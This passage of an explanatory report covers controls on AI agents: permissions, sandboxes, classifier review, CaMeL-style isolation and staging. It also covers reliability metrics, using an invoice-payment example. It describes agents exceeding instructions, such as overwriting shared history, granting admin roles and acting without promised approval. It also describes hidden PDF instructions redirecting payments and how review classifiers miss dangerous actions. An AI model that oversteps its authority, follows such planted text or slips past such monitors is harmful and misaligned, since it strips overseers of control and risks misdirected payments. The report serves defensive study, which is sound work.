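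An organization also can't fully tell what an agent does by reading its code. Naik and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Algen.AI, used language models to rate 30 public agents from 0 to 7 based only on their code and documentation. Their rules cap an agent at 2 unless its safety behaviour has been shown in actual runs. Seventeen agents received a 1 and one received a 2. The models lacked the files they needed to rate the other 12. When the researchers changed the evidence given to the models, only 11 of 22 agents kept their rating. They present the study as a first trial of the method, not as a verdict on the agents.

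A buyer would probably learn more from a sample trace. The vendor can run a task like the chairs invoice in a test account and hand over everything it recorded. The buyer can then try to find out who asked for the payment, which note the agent relied on and which account it used. Any question the buyer can't answer from the test will be no easier to answer after a real mistake.

### Monitoring the people around the agent

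The detail that makes a trace useful to an investigator also makes it intrusive. A full record of an invoice agent's work contains the clerk's emails and the supplier's bank details. If the same agent helps with staffing, the log may also hold a colleague's sick note. A manager could use the timestamps to measure how fast each clerk works, a use nobody agreed to when the company installed the agent. The log also becomes a target for attackers because it gathers material that used to be spread over several systems.

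Privacy concerns have already influenced standards and practice. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required tools that record prompts and answers to offer a way to turn the recording off, partly for privacy. In the Trellix survey, privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents, at 46%. Chan and colleagues raised privacy as a concern about their own proposals.

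Most of the conflict is about the text, not the record of which agent called which tool. A company can keep that record for every run, but keep the text only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and changes to bank details. It can store the text separately, let only a few people open it, and tell employees what it keeps. This approach would cover the €6,180 draft.

If a supplier's PDF contains a hidden instruction, its text is the evidence, and the company may not know that it needed the text until weeks later. Automatic redaction can also remove the account number that an attacker swapped. A partial solution is to log a keyed hash, which software computes from the account number and a secret key. An investigator with the key can then check whether two account numbers match, even though the log contains neither.

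The company decides separately how long to keep the records, subject to any legal minimum. Deleting traces after 90 days protects the clerk, but by September the trace of the session that produced the March note would be gone. The company could save each note's origin with the note itself and still delete the rest of the trace on schedule.

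## Can permissions, approvals and stop buttons keep an agent within bounds?

A company can use a trace in September to find out why the chairs agent drafted a payment of €6,180, but by then the money may be gone. Preventing a bad payment requires earlier controls. The company can limit what the agent is able to do before it starts, check each action, monitor the actions' combined effect, and stop or reverse any harmful actions the other controls miss.

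### Before the agent starts

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) reports that OpenClaw gives every session at least 15 tools, including one that runs any command on the computer. Summarising a document uses only one tool. The paper's system, AgentWarden, predicts the type of task from the user's first message and offers the agent only the tools for that type, which for a summary means four. If it can't identify the type, as in about 12% of sessions, it allows the agent only to read.

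An agent without the command tool can't run a command, even if a document contains instructions to do so. In a trial of 500 tasks, AgentWarden, which limits the tools an agent can use, blocked all 70 attempts to run a command. But it barely helped on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the emails, files and messages an agent reads while doing office tasks. Across 949 test cases, attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. Sidik and Rokach point out that these attacks influence the model through the text it reads, while AgentWarden controls only its tools. A hijacked agent probably doesn't need an unusual tool, since an agent that has to pay suppliers can pay a thief the same way. Limiting the tools had little effect on the agent's normal work. When there were no attacks, it completed 89.7% of the tasks with AgentWarden and 90.7% without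 it.

An allow-list names the actions an agent may take without asking. Its usual weakness is an entry that is too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic found that 5% had rules allowing any command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which are effectively as broad because an interpreter can run almost any program.

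Like Codex, Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, which restricts network access and lets commands write only to the folder where the user started the agent and its subfolders, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability, and adds that anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The chairs agent needs the mailbox, the accounting system and the supplier's website, all of which are outside the sandbox. A sandbox can keep the agent from deleting the clerk's files, but not from making a wrong payment once it has access to those systems.

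Making permissions expire with the task limits later misuse, but a long job may occasionally stop halfway because its access ran out. Some products don't even let users withdraw access manually. Michael and Roesner (2026) report in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that they couldn't withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the access, but an old session kept it and could use it again if reopened. The only permanent remedies they found were changing the operating system's settings, where available, and uninstalling the app.

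### One payment rule, written two ways

Suppose the company allows the chairs agent to release payments under one rule: pay an invoice if it matches an open order, with up to €200 extra for delivery, and only to the account on file for that supplier. Deterministic enforcement means that ordinary code checks each payment and always gives the same answer to the same input. The code might look like this:

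```
check_payment(payment):
    order = find_order(payment.order_number)
    if order is missing or closed:
        REFUSE
    if payment.account is not account_on_file(order.supplier):
        REFUSE
    if already_paid(order) + payment.amount > order.amount + 200:
        ASK A MANAGER
    otherwise:
        ALLOW
```

The alternative is to give another language model an instruction and let it decide:

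> Allow a payment if it fits an open order and the clerk's request. A reasonable delivery charge is fine. Refuse payments to an account that isn't the supplier's. If you are unsure, ask a manager.

The two would probably handle some typical cases as follows.

| Case | Code | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| €6,180 to the account on file | Allows | Very likely allows |
| €6,180 to an account number hidden in the PDF | Refuses | Probably refuses, but not every time |
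| €6,260, because the clerk asked for delivery to the third floor | Asks a manager | May allow, if it receives the clerk's message |
| €6,180 for chairs that never arrived | Allows | Allows, unless it receives the delivery record |
| €6,180 to a thief's account that someone has entered in the supplier register | Allows | Probably allows |

Because the code adds up earlier payments, the agent can't get around the limit by splitting an invoice. No wording in the PDF can change the result either. But the code won't catch problems its programmer didn't anticipate, such as chairs that never arrived, and it depends on the supplier register being right. If the agent can edit the register, it can change the account and then pass the check, so the company has to keep both the check and its data out of the agent's reach. The company also has to maintain the rules and have a manager handle harmless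 exceptions like the third-floor delivery.

Another reason Kaptein and colleagues insist on deterministic rules is that an auditor can rerun them on the logged inputs and get the decision the company originally got. If she reran the check with a reviewing model, she might get a different decision.

### How a reviewing model works in practice

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented case of review by a model. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is also a language model. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

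The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes the tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. A separate scanner checks the tool results for such instructions.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work. The first verdict alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. But the second look also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second look could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

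In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a programmer asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the shared history. The request is related to overwriting the history but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

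An independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used tasks that made the user's aim clear but left the target or the acceptable risk open. The auto mode classifier missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing project files. The instructions were deliberately vague, so 81% isn't an everyday rate, but people do give vague instructions at work.

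The advantage of a reviewing model is that it can block an action nobody wrote a rule against. Inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role didn't fit the request. A programmer could have written a rule against this, but only by anticipating it.

### When two permitted steps leak data

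Checks on single actions, whether by code or by a model that judges only the latest action, can miss harm that comes from combining permitted actions. Suppose the chairs agent is allowed to email suppliers and to read quotes from rival furniture makers so that it can compare prices. If it reads the quotes and then emails the chair supplier, it could reveal what the competitors charge, even though both actions were permitted.

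Kaptein and colleagues write their rules for whole sequences as π(A, P, s\*, Σ), where A is the agent, P the steps it has taken so far, s\* its proposed next step, and Σ what the organization knows about the work of all its agents. The result is the probability that the next step would break the rule. An ordinary permission check is a simple case that uses only A and the type of s\*.

One of their rules is meant to prevent leaks. The organization rates each data source for sensitivity, and the software records the highest rating among the sources the agent has read. If the agent then tries to send something outside, the software scores the action by dividing that rating by the top of the scale. On a scale that goes up to 4, with orders rated 1 and rival quotes rated 3, an email to the supplier scores 0.25 if the agent has read only the order and 0.75 if it has also read the quotes. The company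 could let the first email go and hold the second for a manager. The software needs only the highest rating, so it doesn't have to reread the whole run each time.

The scores πⱼ from several rules combine as v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), which is the probability of breaking at least one rule if they are independent. Ten rules that each give 0.1 combine to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so a company can block ordinary work by adding individually mild rules. Kaptein and colleagues advise running a new rule for a while in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. They also say that current scores mostly reflect how serious a concern is, because nobody has enough labelled cases to turn them into real probabilities.

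The leak rule is crude because it doesn't check the email's contents. It would block a thank-you note, and it would let the quotes through if someone had rated them too low. If the agent writes a program that reads the quotes and sends them, the software may record only one step and miss the leak. Handing work to another agent causes a similar problem unless the rating is passed along with the data. A new run also starts with an empty record, even if the agent's memory still contains the quotes.

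If the software that checks the rules fails, the company has to choose between stopping all its agents and letting them work unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom work for a company developing such software, Kyvvu, recommend stopping the agents wherever a regulator expects guarantees. If the agents handle payments, stopping them at the end of the month could mean that no supplier gets paid.

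### Keeping the document away from the plan

The hidden line in the supplier's PDF is dangerous because the model that reads it also decides what to do next. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, gives these jobs to two different models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) both describe how it works. Applied to the chairs invoice, the steps would be roughly these:

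1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request but never the PDF. It writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the order number and the amount, look up the order, take the bank account from the supplier register and create a payment draft.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line.
3. When it reaches the PDF, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the values the program needs.
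4. The interpreter records where every value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether a value from that source may be used in that way.

The hidden line may well mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't add a step to the program. If the program had taken the bank account from the PDF, the interpreter could still block the payment, because it tracks where the account number came from. CaMeL doesn't ensure that the PDF is accurate, however. The PDF can still list €9,180, and the company needs a rule like the one above to catch the mismatch with the order.

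*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while the agent completed a comparable share of its tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. It also reports that CaMeL was much more secure than marking off untrusted text, repeating the user's instructions or filtering the available tools. This fits AgentWarden's poor result on the same benchmark, although the experiments used different set-ups. The design also extends to several cooperating agents. If one agent's output contains a hostile instruction, the next agent's interpreter treats it as data.

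FIDES, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies information-flow control, an older technique from computer security. Every piece of data carries a label, such as public or confidential, and anything made from it inherits the strictest label among the data used. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary code compares the data's label with the tool's. It allows public data to go to a private destination but blocks confidential data from going to a public one. An email based on the rival quotes would carry the confidential label, so the software would refuse to send it to the chair supplier.

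Labels can be more precise than a rating for the whole run, because they are attached to individual pieces of data. But once a model has read the quotes, anything it writes might reflect them, so the thank-you note is labeled confidential too. A designer can reduce this problem by keeping the quotes in a variable that the model can pass along without reading.

Both approaches reduce flexibility. If the clerk tells the agent to do whatever the supplier's email asks for, no model can write the full program before someone has read the email. Michael and Roesner note this difficulty and add that deterministic systems need exact rules. In CaMeL and FIDES the designers fix those rules, and users can't adapt them. PRUDENTIA, a later system based on FIDES, lets users override the rules, but does so by prompting them during every task.

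### What researchers propose and what products offer

Michael and Roesner examined 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users set permissions for an agent. They checked each for low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. Twelve reduce the user's effort, eleven define their rules formally and twelve enforce them deterministically, three of them by asking the user. None fully achieves all three. Five combine low effort with deterministic enforcement, and two combine low effort with formal rules. Michael and Roesner see no technical obstacle to combining all three in one system, and name PRUDENTIA and AC4A as the closest.

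None of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement software works correctly. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents:

| Product | What the user could control | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approved every action that needed permission | Any way to approve in advance |
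| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing in its remote browser | Any way to allow or forbid an action there |
| Claude | Chose "always allow", "blocked" or "needs approval" for each tool | A way to turn off silent approval by a model |
| Claude Cowork | Approved actions and access to folders | A way to withdraw access to a folder |
| Codex | Approved actions, or switched on review by a model | A way to use that review for some tools and not others |

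In the most extreme case, ChatGPT's agent mode, which uses a browser on OpenAI's computers, opened Gmail without the permission that chat mode requires for the same action. An organization that relied on chat mode's approval requests would not have had that protection in agent mode.

Claude's "needs approval" setting was misleading. With it on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the request was recorded as needing no approval. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose the setting would have expected Claude to ask first. The only way to prevent silent approvals was to block the tool entirely.

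The products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could judge them only from the outside, and some details have probably changed since. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. That makes review by a model more visible, because the mode has a name and a switch, but also more common.

### Why people approve without reading

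When code can't decide and a model isn't reliable enough, a company can ask a person to decide. Meta's Rule of Two relies on human approval for the riskiest combinations of access. But approval works as a check only if the person reads the request.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of them, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But it helps explain how people get into the habit of approving requests without reading them closely, because someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands, often in the middle of other work, has little reason to study the next one.

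Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Early in a session, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they blocked only about 5%.

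The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. An accountant guarding her employer's bank account might do much better. Anthropic also published the results to argue for its own product. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is far too low to make such approval a dependable safeguard.

Anthropic also compared sessions from real work that its safety software had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

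People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they approve a single action. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people read the plans, but it overstates how well plan reviews work as a safeguard, because users may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

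Some users stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, presumably from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in. That can work for code, which a programmer can correct later, but it is riskier for payments and emails because the first wrong step may be impossible to undo.

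Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment still got through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises running the agent in an isolated environment even with auto mode on.

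For the chairs agent, the company could ask its manager to approve the release of payments but not each lookup. Once a day, she could get a list showing each supplier, the amount, any difference from the order and whether the bank details have changed recently. Kaptein and colleagues argue that when to ask and what to show matter more than the approval itself. A manager who sees only the final payment can't know that the agent read a suspicious PDF an hour earlier.

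### What a stop button leaves behind

Suppose order 4417 should have been for 30 chairs. The agent cancels it and is about to place a new one when the clerk presses stop. The company now has no order, which is worse than if the agent had finished or never started. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that work through typed commands. Their changes persist, so later work can build on a faulty intermediate state. After a halt, somebody has to find out how far the agent got, using the trace from the previous run as a list of things to check.

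Where the stop takes effect also matters. A message in the conversation is only more text for the model, and Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw had no effect. A button in the harness can end the agent loop, so that the model gets no further turn, but it won't necessarily stop a program the agent started in the background or the work of another agent. If the company cancels the agent's access tokens, services that check the token on every request will refuse further requests from any of them, but a payment the bank has already accepted will still go through.

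Software can also stop an agent. Auto mode hands decisions back to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead. These limits help when an agent keeps trying to get around a refusal. But a single request can do the harm, as it did with the PocketOS agent, and the limits don't help if the classifier allows that request.

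Whether the company can repair the damage depends on the action:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | What helps beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a payment draft | Yes, it deletes the draft | Nothing more |
| Changing a file | Yes, if an earlier version exists | Automatic version history |
| Deleting a database | Only from a backup, or while the deletion is pending | Separate backups and delayed deletion |
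| Ordering chairs | Only if the supplier agrees | A pause before the order goes out |
| Releasing a payment | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | A daily batch that a person releases |
| Emailing confidential quotes | No, the recipient has read them | A check before sending |

### Trying an action out first

With staging, an agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the real system only after a check. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that stages every command a programming agent wants to run, because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. For example, a standard command for cleaning up and rebuilding a project can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a separate file defines what the command does.

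Caper saves the state of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the command with the network switched off. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. A reviewing model gets a short report of these effects and compares them with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason so it can try something safer.

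Wu and colleagues tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which a normal programming request can lead to harm. They also built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in harm and the share that the agent completed safely.

| System | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harm | Hidden harm: completed safely |
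|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

In this test, auto mode used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of Anthropic's model, so auto mode's results may differ from what customers get. Part of Caper's lead over auto mode also comes from running the agent in different software. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, harm on SABER was 10.0%.

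YoloFS is an earlier staging system that shows the agent what changed and relies on it to undo any damage. In the hidden-harm tasks, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs. Of the other 36 runs, 33 ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval, partly because undoing a file change doesn't bring back a password that has already left the computer.

The reviewing model also raised fewer false alarms when it could see a command's real effects. For each of the 102 tasks, Wu and colleagues made a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. When the model had to predict the effects from the command and its files, it prevented most of the harm but blocked 61.8% of the twins. When it was shown the observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of them.

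Caper made the agent less useful on SABER, where the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper and 57.4% without any approval. Caper typically took about three seconds to review a command. It reviews only shell commands, and it assumes that a program will behave the same way later as it does in the trial. A malicious program could detect the isolated workspace and wait to act until it runs outside it. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

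Caper can undo a command only because nothing leaves the workspace during the trial. The chairs agent can't test a €6,180 payment this way, because the bank doesn't offer a trial copy of its system. The nearest equivalent is the payment draft, which shows the amount and the account before any money moves. If the manager releases drafts once a day, the supplier may wait until the afternoon for its money, but the company has until then to find the mistake.

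## How predictable are agents, and how is that measured?

The manager can review the daily list of payment drafts faster if she can tell which ones the agent is likely to get wrong. If it fails only on credit notes, she can check those and release the rest. But if it fails on one invoice in ten without any pattern, she has to check every draft, and the agent saves her much less time.

### Why the same request gives different results

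A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. The software then picks the next token at random using these probabilities, a process called sampling. Suppose the chairs agent has just looked up the order and only two next steps are likely. Searching its notes has a score of 2, and drafting the payment straight away has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent searches its notes first 73% of the time, and at 0.5, 88% of the time. At zero, the software always takes the step with the higher score.

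An agent at temperature zero should therefore repeat itself exactly, but it often doesn't. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of addition. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 typically comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds from the left and 0.6 if it adds from the right. On a shared server, the order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding may determine which one the model picks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variation it still found at temperature zero to effects like these. Vendors of the reasoning models it tested don't let users set the temperature, so some of the variation in those models is probably ordinary sampling.

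A one-token difference between two runs matters more in an agent than in a chatbot. If it changes the next tool call, the harness adds a different result to the prompt, and every later step in the two runs is based on different text.

The world around the agent changes too. The supplier may redesign its website, the accounting system may time out, or the vendor may replace the model. Memory also causes variation, as in the two offices whose agents had different notes. A programmer can hold the temperature and sometimes the model version constant, but can't prevent changes to the supplier's website.

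### Average success and repeated success

Most benchmarks report an agent's average success rate. If an agent handles an invoice correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that all five of five runs succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. This measure is called pass^k, where k is the number of runs. The chance that at least one run succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. A company that pays suppliers needs pass^k, because it can't pay an invoice five times and keep only the best result.

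By the same arithmetic, a short trial is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails one time in ten will complete five demonstrations without a mistake more often than not.

Repeated runs of one task, like repeated attacks on one model, aren't really independent. When τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, appeared in 2024, the best agents succeeded on fewer than half of its retail tasks in a single run and on fewer than a quarter in all of eight runs, according to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on every run of every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 0.4% of tasks. A result near a quarter would mean that the agents could nearly always do some tasks, while their success on others was largely luck.

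Two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. Suppose one always fails on the same ten invoices out of 100 and handles the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing on each. Both average ten mistakes per 100 invoices, but a manager can learn which invoices the first agent can't handle.

### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, where good average performance isn't enough. They identified four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve measures for agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

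| Dimension | Question | How the Princeton group measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on the same task? | Compares results, actions and costs across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Breaks tools, changes data formats or rewords the request, then divides the new success rate by the normal one |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence track its success? | Asks the agent how sure it is and compares the answer with the result |
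| Safety | Does it break rules, and how much harm could that do? | Has another model read the trace and grade any violations |

Predictability has a narrow meaning here, so an operator who wants to know beforehand what an agent will do also needs to know how consistent and robust it is.

For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The score is the mean over all tasks of (2p − 1)². With five runs per task, the possible scores are these:

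| Successes in 5 runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1 |

If an agent attempts three tasks five times each and succeeds five times on the first, four on the second and twice on the third, it scores (1 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3, or 0.47. A single failure in five runs lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36. An agent that always fails gets full marks, because the formula measures only whether the runs agree. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would still average 0.2 rather than 0, since some tasks would have four or five matching results by luck.

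The first version of this formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Four readers independently reported the error, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard. Outcome-consistency scores from the original preprint are therefore too low, and they still circulate.

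Two further measures compare the agent's actions across runs. One checks whether it uses the same types of action in similar proportions, and the other whether it uses them in the same sequence. Suppose the chairs agent looks up the order, searches its notes, opens the website and drafts the payment, then swaps the first two steps on the next run. The types and proportions match, so the first score is 1. The second score depends on how many steps must change to turn one sequence into the other. Here, two of the four must change, so the score is 0.5.

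The last consistency measure covers an agent's use of resources such as money, time and tool calls. The score is exp(−c), where c is the standard deviation of each resource divided by its mean, averaged across resources. An agent whose resource use typically varies by half its average scores about 0.61.

### A small example of calibration and discrimination

A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. To score calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group the tasks by stated confidence and calculate the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1.

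Discrimination is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A third measure, the Brier score, combines the other two. Here it is 1 minus the mean of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose three agents each process ten invoices and get seven right.

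| Agent | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| C | 95% | 25% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated but of little help, because the manager can't use its confidence scores to pick which three invoices to check. With Agent B, which is overconfident, she can catch every mistake by checking the three invoices with the lowest confidence. The two agents have almost the same Brier score, which is the only measure the Princeton group uses for its predictability dimension. A buyer who wants an agent to sort its own work for review should therefore look at discrimination separately.

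The researchers ask for the confidence rating after the agent has finished the task. A low rating can still lead a manager to stop a payment that the agent has only drafted, but once the agent has sent the money, the manager can only use the rating to decide where to start looking.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because including it in an average would hide rare disasters. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations, where the most severe count as 1, and subtract the result from 1.

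Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and wipes a database in one task out of a hundred. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Including that in the average would raise the agent's overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The researchers suggest treating safety as a separate condition an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

### What the tests of 15 models found

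Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the 26 that the auditors had verified. Each agent attempted every task five times, and the researchers also tested the agents with reworded requests, faulty tools and changed data formats.

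Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcomes still varied too much from run to run, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task. The agents usually chose similar types of action across runs but varied the order. Most coped well with faulty tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request, for instance with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried customer.

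Calibration clearly improved in the newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than their predecessors. An agent's confidence may therefore reflect its overall failure rate more accurately without indicating which tasks it will fail. Newer models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which is a concern for anyone planning to let an agent handle payments.

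Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show the pattern in two OpenAI models on the verified τ-bench tasks.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Share without a rule violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

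GPT-5.5's outcome consistency score of 0.829 means that its result changed between runs on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks, compared with six to eight for GPT-5.2. The newer model succeeded much more often, but its results varied between runs on about as many tasks. The small increase in violations probably means nothing with so few tasks.

An agent's predictability depends at least as much on the type of work as on the model version. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. τ-bench gives an agent a fixed set of tools in a closed simulation, while GAIA sends it onto the web. The chairs agent does some of both, so neither figure can be applied to it directly.

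The Princeton group calls the overall gains in reliability "small", a judgment that depends partly on the scale. On the Princeton dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate succeeds 80.0% of the time and scores 0.85. Between the two, the failure rate falls by about three-quarters and the shortfall from perfect reliability by about half, so reliability improves, but less than accuracy. A third of the reliability score is robustness, where almost every agent is already close to the maximum and has little room to improve.

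In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It had no results for Claude Opus 5 or any later model, so these tests don't show whether the pattern holds for the models organizations are now buying.

### From five hours to 27 minutes

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a human expert would take, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which its predicted success rate is 80%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task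 length.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortened the tasks by a factor of almost eleven.

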